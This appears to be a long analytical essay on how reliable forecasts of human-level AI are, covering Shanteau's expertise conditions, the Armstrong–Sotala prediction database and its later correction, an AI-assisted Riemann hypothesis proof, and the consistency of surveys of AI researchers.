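Forecasters do get some feedback on the final date, but until human-level AI arrives, it can only show that a date was too early. A prediction of human-level AI by 2000 has already failed, but if the right answer is 2035, someone who says 2080 won't find out for years that this is too late. Forecasters who learn from failed dates will therefore tend to move theirs later, whether or not they should.

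Decision aids have improved a great deal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. These contests use questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. A bot can answer a question about human-level AI just as easily, but its record on short-term questions may be a poor guide to the accuracy of that answer.

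### Two easier questions

The same researchers face very different conditions when they forecast next year's best score on a named benchmark or the year AI will reach a narrow milestone.

| Helpful feature | Next year's benchmark score | Year of a narrow milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Mixed: the test stays the same while models change | Poor: models may change many times first |
| Decisions about things | Mostly good: the question is about a program's score | Mixed: someone has to keep working towards it |
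| Experts agree on stimuli | Good: everyone has the same past scores | Mixed: the definition is public, but progress may be secret |
| More predictable problems | Fairly good: past scores are a guide, though jumps happen | Varies: good for a steady trend, poor if the milestone needs a new idea |
| Some errors expected | Good: a miss costs little | Good: a miss costs little |
| Repetitive tasks | Good: developers publish new scores all year | Mixed: each milestone falls once, but many are similar |
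| Feedback available | Good: the answer comes within a year or so | Mixed: the answer is clear but may take decades |
| Objective analysis available | Good: the score settles the question | Good if the definition is precise |
| Problem decomposable | Mixed: the usual trend is easier to estimate than jumps | Mixed: it helps only if the steps are known |
| Decision aids common | Good: anyone can fit a trend line | Mixed: trend lines need something measurable |

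The benchmark question has most of the good features in Shanteau's table, the milestone question is mixed on most rows, and the question about human-level AI has only one good feature without qualification. AI researchers have the same training whichever question they answer, so the table gives a reason to distrust their forecasts of human-level AI but doesn't show that they are bad forecasters in general.

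The 2026 panel answered all three kinds of question. The median expert expected the METR record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of that year, gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and put AGI at 2050 on the condition above. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, 2028 and 2047. METR's May figure was already close to both groups' year-end forecasts. Good conditions evidently don't guarantee good forecasts, but they let the panellists discover within weeks that progress was faster than they had expected.

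### Grind and insight

Whether AI timelines are predictable depends largely on how much of the remaining work is grind, which people can finish with known methods and enough money, and how much needs a new insight. Armstrong and colleagues treat the difference between grind and insight as one of degree.

Armstrong and Sotala thought managers were often good at predicting grind, as long as they weren't directly involved in the project. Announced release dates for video games are often optimistic but rarely absurd, even though the games take a lot of creative work. Their most extreme example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Individual engineers have good and bad years, but the combined output of thousands of them follows a fairly smooth curve.

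A little arithmetic shows why adding up many pieces of work helps. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, one after another, and each takes a month on average with a standard deviation of a month. Any single task is very uncertain. If the delays are independent, though, the whole project takes 100 months with a standard deviation of only 10, so an 80% range runs from about 87 to 113 months. (If one cause delays every task, such as a shortage of chips, the errors no longer cancel out.)

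Now suppose the project needs one new idea, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone will have it. The 80% range for the wait runs from about 5 to 114 years, which happens to be close to Armstrong's range of 5 to 100 years for human-level AI. Even this example makes forecasting easier than it really is, because it assumes the yearly chance is known and never changes.

Armstrong and Sotala noted that the wait for AI would be shorter and easier to predict if any one of several insights were enough to produce it. With five such insights, each independent and with a 2% chance of arriving per year, the 80% range for the first shrinks to between 1 and 23 years. They wanted good grounds for believing in these alternative routes before anyone relied on them. If AI needs all five insights, the wait is longer.

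Even so, a forecast based on grind isn't necessarily better than one based on insight. A forecaster who overlooks an idea that still has to be discovered will produce a narrow range around the wrong date. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accepted grind forecasts only from people who could show that grind was enough, and they thought forecasts of whole brain emulation were among the few that showed this.

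### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They acknowledged that the conjecture's age was a hint that a solution probably wasn't imminent. They added that the arrival of human-level AI might be even harder to predict, since mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove.

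Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code, and several independent programs had checked it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked new results by how well people had "digested" them and put this proof last.

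Forecasters had expected the proof much later. Around November 2025, the combined forecast of 21 users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was December 2059. A Metaculus forecast discussed in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and at 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. About a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

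This supports what Armstrong and Sotala said about insight. They chose the example 14 years in advance, so they couldn't have picked it because forecasters had got it wrong. But it is only one case. The forecasters also weren't a sample of AI researchers, so the case can't show whether researchers would have done better.

The available clues conflicted. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* described a problem that most mathematicians left alone. Before the proof, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it quickly gave up and turned to a related question. On 19 October, however, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version. In hindsight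 that was the clue to follow, but nobody had a record of similar cases showing how long it usually takes to get from the weaker version to the full one.

Some of the best evidence was also private. The timeline in Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November, four days before the release. For at least those four days, the date was hard to predict only for outsiders. When someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within a 40-day window, its answer was 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the effort had already succeeded.

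The case also shows that a problem can do well on one row of Shanteau's table without doing well on another. The Riemann hypothesis did about as well as possible on objective analysis, since the statement was precise and computers could check a proof within a day. That made it easy to tell whether someone had solved the problem, but it didn't help anyone predict when that would happen.

Forecasters seem to have done better when they didn't have to predict which problem would be solved. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI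 solution to another of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It is easier to predict that at least one of six problems will be solved than that a particular one will. If each has an independent 10% chance of being solved by some date, there is a 47% chance that at least one is.

Even then, forecasters have to predict what people will do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), co-written by Philip Tetlock, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. For 2030, the median was only about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. He had read the rules and found that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. His 2% may therefore turn out to be a good forecast, even though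 AI solved Millennium problems in 2026.

The proof also makes it harder to separate laborious work from insight. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two earlier approaches and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then far outpaced him near the end. If AI systems can supply ideas of this quality, a company can get more attempts at an insight by paying for more computing. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts that OpenAI announced on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. Nobody could have predicted when each problem would be solved, but someone who knew the rate might have estimated the next year's total fairly well, much as an insurer can predict how many customers will die without knowing which.

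This matters for human-level AI only if the remaining obstacles are similar. Progress may become more predictable as well as faster if it needs many modest ideas and AI systems can produce them. But if it depends on one idea that nobody can describe, the wide range remains. One possible objection is that the Riemann hypothesis was simply easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who accepted this point but added that better AI algorithms might also be "easier than expected."

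The proof changed forecasts of other insights. Armstrong and Sotala's other example was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, prediction markets had given a 5% chance of an answer before 2028, and a week later they gave more than 50%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low. If one event can multiply a probability by ten, the earlier figure can't have been based on much evidence.

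### Does the table only separate easy problems from hard ones?

In a 2012 online discussion of Shanteau's list, one commenter suggested renaming the two columns "easy problem" and "hard problem". If the columns differ only in difficulty, we learn nothing new by applying the list to AI timelines, because we already knew they were hard to predict.

But tasks can be hard in different ways. Chess takes many years to master, and chess masters are on Shanteau's list of good performers. Guessing the result of a coin toss takes no training, and a lifetime of practice won't improve the guesses. The table is about whether practice can produce skill, not how much practice it takes. The objection is stronger against the row on predictability, which comes close to restating that some things are hard to predict.

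Another reply in the same discussion repeated Shanteau's point that fields move from the poor column to the good one as they mature. One participant added that the lower rows look easier to change than the upper ones, and that a bad result in the upper rows is mainly a reason to widen one's error bars. This is a sensible way to apply the table to AI timelines, because forecasters can collect feedback and build better models but can't stop AI from changing while they study it.

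### Has AI forecasting moved?

AI timeline forecasting meets several of the conditions in the lower rows of the table. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts on questions precise enough to score. The wait for answers varies widely. The METR questions produced useful evidence in 18 days, while a question about AI's share of American electricity use in 2030 takes several years, and one about human-level AI may take decades.

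AI forecasting may have moved further from meeting Shanteau's condition that experts agree on the stimuli, because experts don't all have the same evidence. Alpöge worked with a model that Anthropic hadn't released, so outsiders who tried to judge what AI could do in mathematics were looking at weaker systems. Researchers at one company also can't see everything that a rival has built.

Quick feedback helps forecasters predict the final date only to the extent that the measured tasks resemble the work that remains. METR's benchmark covers software, but the panel's definition of AGI requires a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. A forecaster could predict the software results perfectly and still not know how long it will take AI to match the best nurse managers or diplomats.

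Häggström argues that the link is closer than this because skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may therefore soon be able to improve AI itself, and the other occupations could then follow quickly. Mowshowitz quotes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who limited it to abilities that one can definitely test. A computer can check a proof, and researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but it is harder to check whether a diplomat gave good advice. Results in mathematics and software are good evidence about the date if progress on testable work carries over to everything else, but could otherwise make forecasters too confident about it.

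The panel's experts and superforecasters also responded differently to the same news. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, panel members estimated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, about twice as much. Neither group will find out until 2040 whether it raised its estimate too much or too little.

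## Did the record of past AI predictions confirm the argument?

Besides relying on Shanteau's table, Armstrong and Sotala examined AI predictions made since 1950 and concluded that the record matched the theory. They wrote that experts contradicted one another and that expert predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and the same as older predictions that had already failed. The experts did disagree, but neither comparison supports Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion.

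### The database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include a philosopher's claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

Very few of the 95 came in a convenient form such as "a 50% chance by 2040". Armstrong therefore went through the list and reduced each one to a single year, using these rules:

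- For a range of years, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, take that year.
- For a group of experts, take the median expert's date.
- If someone dated only a more limited AI or a superintelligent one, take that date unchanged.

Some phrases required judgment to interpret. For example, "during this century" could be a range or a deadline. Armstrong posted the spreadsheet online in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012), along with a copy that left out his estimates so that others could make their own independently.

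Reducing a prediction to one year discards the forecaster's uncertainty. Armstrong's own 80% range of 2017 to 2112 would become 2064, the same as if he had been sure of that year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the data, removing duplicates, surveys that Wang and Potter had entered as one person's prediction, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few missing predictions and ended up with 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. When AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each person seemed to think AI more likely than not, the median was 2037. That seven-year difference is small compared with the gaps between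 individual predictors, so the choice of rules probably doesn't matter much for the main results.

### The original findings

The predicted dates varied widely. Armstrong and colleagues put the standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the average, at 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. They left out predictions beyond 2100, of which Armstrong and Sotala counted seven, so these figures understate the disagreement. In 2007 Armstrong had predicted that AI would arrive in 2207, a date he no longer stood by in 2012. Including that prediction alone would raise the overall standard deviation from 26 years to a little over 30.

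People's predictions agreed more on how many years away human-level AI was than on the year it would arrive. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but far enough away that the researcher may well have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

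Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and the number of years they gave until AI would arrive also looked similar to the number in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions might well have the same biases as the failed ones.

Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007 and named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly wrote on his blog, The Technium, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower version, that people expect AI at the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years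 of the predictor's expected death.

A 30-year-old who expects AI in 15 years fits Kelly's wording of the law but counts against it in this test. AI Impacts instead checked whether older people predict shorter waits, as they should if people tend to predict that AI will arrive within their lifetimes. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

### The misread column

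Armstrong first presented the results in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post in which he described the 62 as having some expertise in relevant fields and the 33 as "amateurs". The paper makes the same distinction in more formal language. But on 17 May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

The dataset had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a date. They covered an outside view (reasoning from similar past cases), a causal model, a non-causal model such as a trend line, a philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, a restatement of an earlier prediction, and "unclear". Armstrong and Sotala apparently mistook the "expert authority" column for a list of experts.

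Grace worked out from the comments in the spreadsheet that a mark in this column meant either that an expert had given a date from intuition without further justification or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. Sorting by this column would therefore have put an AI researcher who backed up a date with a model among the "non-experts" and a journalist who passed on a researcher's hunch among the "experts".

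The mistake was visible in the counts, because exactly 62 predictions had a mark in the "expert authority" column and 33 didn't, the same sizes as the paper's two groups. No other column looked like a plausible source for the labels, and Sotala himself suggested that they must have come from this one. According to Grace, both authors agree that the finding rested on the error.

Five people even appeared in both groups: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Each had made at least one prediction with a mark in the column and at least one without. As Grace remarked, it is less surprising that experts and non-experts make similar predictions "when they are literally the same people". But these entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they weren't the main problem. Other people were in the wrong group. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both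 work on AI, were among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts.

Grace found only about ten of the 95 entries obviously in the wrong group, though she thought another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. The column therefore did have something to do with expertise. But mixing up two groups makes them look more alike, which is what the original comparison found, so we can't tell from it whether the real groups differed.

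Armstrong and Sotala also found by accident that predictions resting on expert authority look much like other predictions. Grace doubted that this meant much either, because whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion seems fairly random. The date Kurzweil predicts, for example, doesn't change much depending on whether he mentions computer hardware.

The 2014 paper repeats the comparison, including the standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. It came out two years before the correction and uses the same data, so it isn't independent evidence. Even with correct labels, two groups with equal spreads could have very different average dates.

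### Regrouping the predictors

Grace didn't have time to redo the analysis with a proper list of experts. The nearest substitute is AI Impacts' division of the predictors into AGI researchers (who work specifically on building general AI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong used the same four groups to calculate new figures for Grace's post. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000, while Armstrong's percentages cover a somewhat different set.

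| Group | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The median AI researcher outside AGI expected human-level AI 18 years later than the median AGI researcher and 50 years earlier than the median outsider. But these medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others, and a couple of extra people could easily change the 50-year gap by decades. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

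Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show who was right. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to become AGI researchers. AI Impacts notes that the second effect can occur without anyone being biased. Suppose 100 students make honest guesses about the date, some too early and some too late, and only the 20 with the earliest guesses go into the field. The field's average guess will then be too early.

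The original finding would have been weak evidence against experts even if it had been correct. AI Impacts observes that laypeople may get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups will agree however good the experts are.

### What the spread proves

The argument from disagreement doesn't need anyone to sort the predictors into groups, so the misread column leaves it intact. It also gives a definite result without our having to know when AI arrives. For any set of predicted dates,

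mean squared error = variance + (average date − true date)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose three people predict 2010, 2040 and 2070. Their average is 2040 and the variance is 600. If AI arrives in 2030, they are off by 20, 10 and 40 years, so the mean squared error is (400 + 100 + 1,600) / 3 = 700. That equals the variance of 600 plus 100, the square of the average's ten-year error. If AI arrives in 2040, the average is right, but the mean squared error is still 600.

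The last term can't be negative, so the root-mean-square error of the individual dates (the square root of the mean squared error) is at least as large as their standard deviation of 26 years, whatever the true date. If the average date is 20 years off, the error rises to about 33 years. A planner who picked one of these predictors at random should therefore have expected to be wrong by decades.

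The spread of the predictions doesn't show whether a planner could rely on their average, because the formula works equally well whether the average is exactly right or a century off. If the predictors' errors were independent and no more likely to be early than late, the average of about 90 dates would typically be off by less than three years. That estimate is much too optimistic, because people who predict AI read one another's work and share assumptions, and averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that although individual predictions were undoubtedly often off by many decades, the aggregate "may still be quite informative", but the database doesn't show whether it is.

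All of this assumes that the predictors were talking about the same event. If half of them predicted one kind of AI for 2030 and the other half predicted a more advanced kind for 2070, the standard deviation would be 20 years even if every prediction was exactly right.

Some of the spread undoubtedly comes from differences in what forecasters were predicting. In a series of interviews, the AI researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. According to Open Philanthropy, I. J. Good once guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that it would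 happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

Armstrong's rules mixed definitions further by accepting dates for limited AI and for superintelligence. He thought this was acceptable because there were few of either, in roughly equal numbers. That should barely change the average, but early dates for limited AI and late dates for superintelligence both increase the spread. Nobody has worked out how much of the 26-year spread comes from disagreement about definitions. It's hard to believe that all of it does, since the definitions would have to describe events several decades apart.

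### Always twenty years away

More than a third of all the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This is worrying because forecasters kept giving the same range as the decades went by, as though nothing they learned made any difference. A cluster like this in a single year would not be suspicious, since some range has to be the most popular.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares predictions from before and after 2000 and finds that the predicted waits for AI were distributed in much the same way. The two distributions differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between a prediction's date and the predicted wait was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so opinion had little time to change.

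Predicting the same wait decade after decade can also be reasonable. If someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, their median wait is 20 years. They could consistently answer "20 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that predictors were following their own interests, though one could criticize this particular model for keeping the yearly chance fixed as computers became faster. AI Impacts found weak evidence of a cluster around 20 years and little evidence that bias caused it.

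Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw. By 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed, so short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, all three 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, even though people predicted in the same way each time.

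We should therefore expect failed predictions to have shorter timelines than the full set. If the two look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala reported, then later predictors probably differed from earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala inferred nearly the opposite. Directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000 is a better guide, and it suggests that people's habits changed little. That is some reason for distrust, but a weaker one than the paper's phrase "uncanny similarity" implied.

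The database also couldn't show that anyone was good at this, since a date can only fail until human-level AI arrives.

### Who publishes a prediction?

People choose whether to publish a prediction, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so. One reader made this point in a comment on Armstrong's original post and suggested separating volunteered predictions from surveys. The early data is also biased. Armstrong noticed that nobody in the database before the 1990s predicted a wait of more than fifty years, because the pessimists of the time tended to say that AI was impossible. Those pessimists gave no date, so they were left out of the timeline analysis.

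A poll from 1972 provides a rare check. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a 2013 post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf, gives the 63 answers:

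| Years until adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Sotala sorted the database into the same categories and found that its predictors were clearly more optimistic than the poll's respondents. He called this a single data point. The comparison also isn't ideal, because most of the database is decades newer than the poll.

AI Impacts made a closer comparison with the six public statements in its dataset from before 1980. All six were predictions of AI in less than 30 years, whereas 46 of Michie's 63 respondents (73%) chose 50 years or more. The chance that six respondents picked at random would all have chosen 20 years or less is well under one in a thousand. The difference is too large to dismiss, although six statements is a very small sample and the poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected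 AI in 35 years had to round up or down.

The famous AI optimists of the 1960s and 1970s seem not to have been typical of their colleagues. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers in Michie's poll had not yet been proved wrong. The median answer was 2022, which was too early on most definitions but far better than the public predictions of AI before the end of the twentieth century. Michie himself cautioned that an objective basis for forecasting was "lacking at present" and that one could only collect samples of subjective opinion.

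AI Impacts has also compared more recent public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though the matching was crude and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. AI Impacts estimates that optimists' tendency to become experts has a larger effect, making the median date around two decades earlier. These are guesses from small samples, but both effects push published expert predictions towards dates that are too early.

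### What survives the correction

Without the misread column, nothing in the database shows that experts and non-experts predict alike. Several of Armstrong and Sotala's other points remain:

- The predicted dates were decades apart. If they concern the same event, their root-mean-square error is at least 26 years.
- Thirty-four of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This total is the same however one divides the predictors, though it doesn't prove bias.
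- People didn't tend to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths.
- The argument from Shanteau's table never used the spreadsheet, so it is exactly as strong as it was before 2016.

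## Do AI researchers answer timeline surveys consistently?

Nobody can score a prediction of human-level AI before it arrives, but surveys already allow several checks of whether AI researchers give the same answer twice. If they don't, at least one of the answers is wrong. Consistency is poor for human-level AI and rather better for narrow milestones.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Shanteau and David Weiss proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in 2003 for fields without an answer key, such as livestock judging. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, give it as a ratio:

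CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again. For numerical answers, a standard statistical method called analysis of variance gives both measures.

Suppose two forecasters estimate how many years AI will take to reach three milestones, and then answer the same questions again a week later.

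| | Milestone A | Milestone B | Milestone C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4, then 6 | 14, then 16 | 24, then 26 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| David | 5, then 15 | 10, then 20 | 15, then 25 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Clara's averages for the milestones are 5, 15 and 25, and her overall average is 15. The squared distances from 15 add up to 200. Multiplying by the two repeats and then dividing by two, which is one less than the number of milestones, gives a discrimination of 200. Each of her six answers is one year from her average for that milestone, so the squared differences add up to 6, and dividing by the three milestones gives an inconsistency of 2. David's answers differ between milestones only about as much as they would if he thought all three were equally distant and his answers varied randomly.

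A forecaster can easily do well on one half of the ratio alone. For example, one who answers "20 years" for every milestone is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish easy milestones from hard ones.

A high CWS score doesn't show that the answers are right. If a third forecaster gives all of Clara's answers plus 30 years, that person also scores 100, but at most one of them can be right. Weiss and colleagues call a high score necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They tested the index on two tasks with known answers. The correlation between ranking by CWS and ranking by accuracy was .46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and .68 for 12 golfers putting at targets. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer agreed well with accuracy on both tasks. That is mildly encouraging for surveys, though it may not carry over to forecasting, since the students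 already knew how to do arithmetic.

The large surveys of AI researchers don't supply the data for the index, because no respondent answers the same question twice. Instead, the organisers randomly split respondents into groups and give each group a different wording of the question. If the wording didn't matter, the groups would give about the same answer, so a large gap means that many people would have answered differently if they had been given another wording.

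### Who the surveys asked, and what

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists several early surveys with fewer than 50 respondents, some of them from conferences on general AI. Until 2016, every survey that asked for the date by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI had a median answer between 2035 and 2050.

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known poll of that period in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It produced the medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 quoted near the start of this account. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 (31%) replied. The invitees were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most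 human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later thought they should have explained what "most" meant.

The AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI attendees the headline median would probably have been eight to ten years later. People who think the question is confused may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

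The largest series of timeline surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts. She invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. She drew on two conferences at first and on six venues from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, and respondents received $50. Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the 2023 round appears to be the newest with published results. Its forecasts are three years old, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers think now.

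The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more recent, but most of its experts don't do AI research. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff. The date of 2050 discussed earlier comes from wave 8, in spring 2026. The median expert also gave 2039 as the date for a 25% chance and 2065 for 75%, again assuming that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (wave 9) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (wave 10) covered risks and benefits, so 2050 seems to be the panel's most recent forecast of when AGI will arrive.

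| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | Machines can do every task / every occupation better and more cheaply | 2061 / 2136 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same two questions | 2060 / 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same two questions | 2047 / 2116 |
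| LEAP wave 8, 2026 | Standing panel | Not comparable | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast from 1,714 answers to one question was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. This is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from 774 answers to another question was a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. This is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

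The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the second date was 69 years later. The gap was larger in the earlier rounds, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a machine doing a job such as midwifery may well lead someone to give a later date for all occupations.

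That could make 2116 the more thoughtful answer, since the date of full automation depends on the hardest job to automate. Respondents may also have read "every task" loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it a very high bar, quite different from many or most tasks, and not limited to intellectual ones. If respondents had something like "most tasks" in mind, their beliefs could be consistent. But then 2047 wouldn't be their answer to the question as written, and quoting it next to the official definition would misreport what they think.

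Answers to a third set of questions in the same survey implied a date close to the earlier of the other two. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. If a researcher thinks the area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when the question was about every task and 93 when it was about every occupation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each researcher described a single area, and human-level AI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

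### Asking for a year or for a probability

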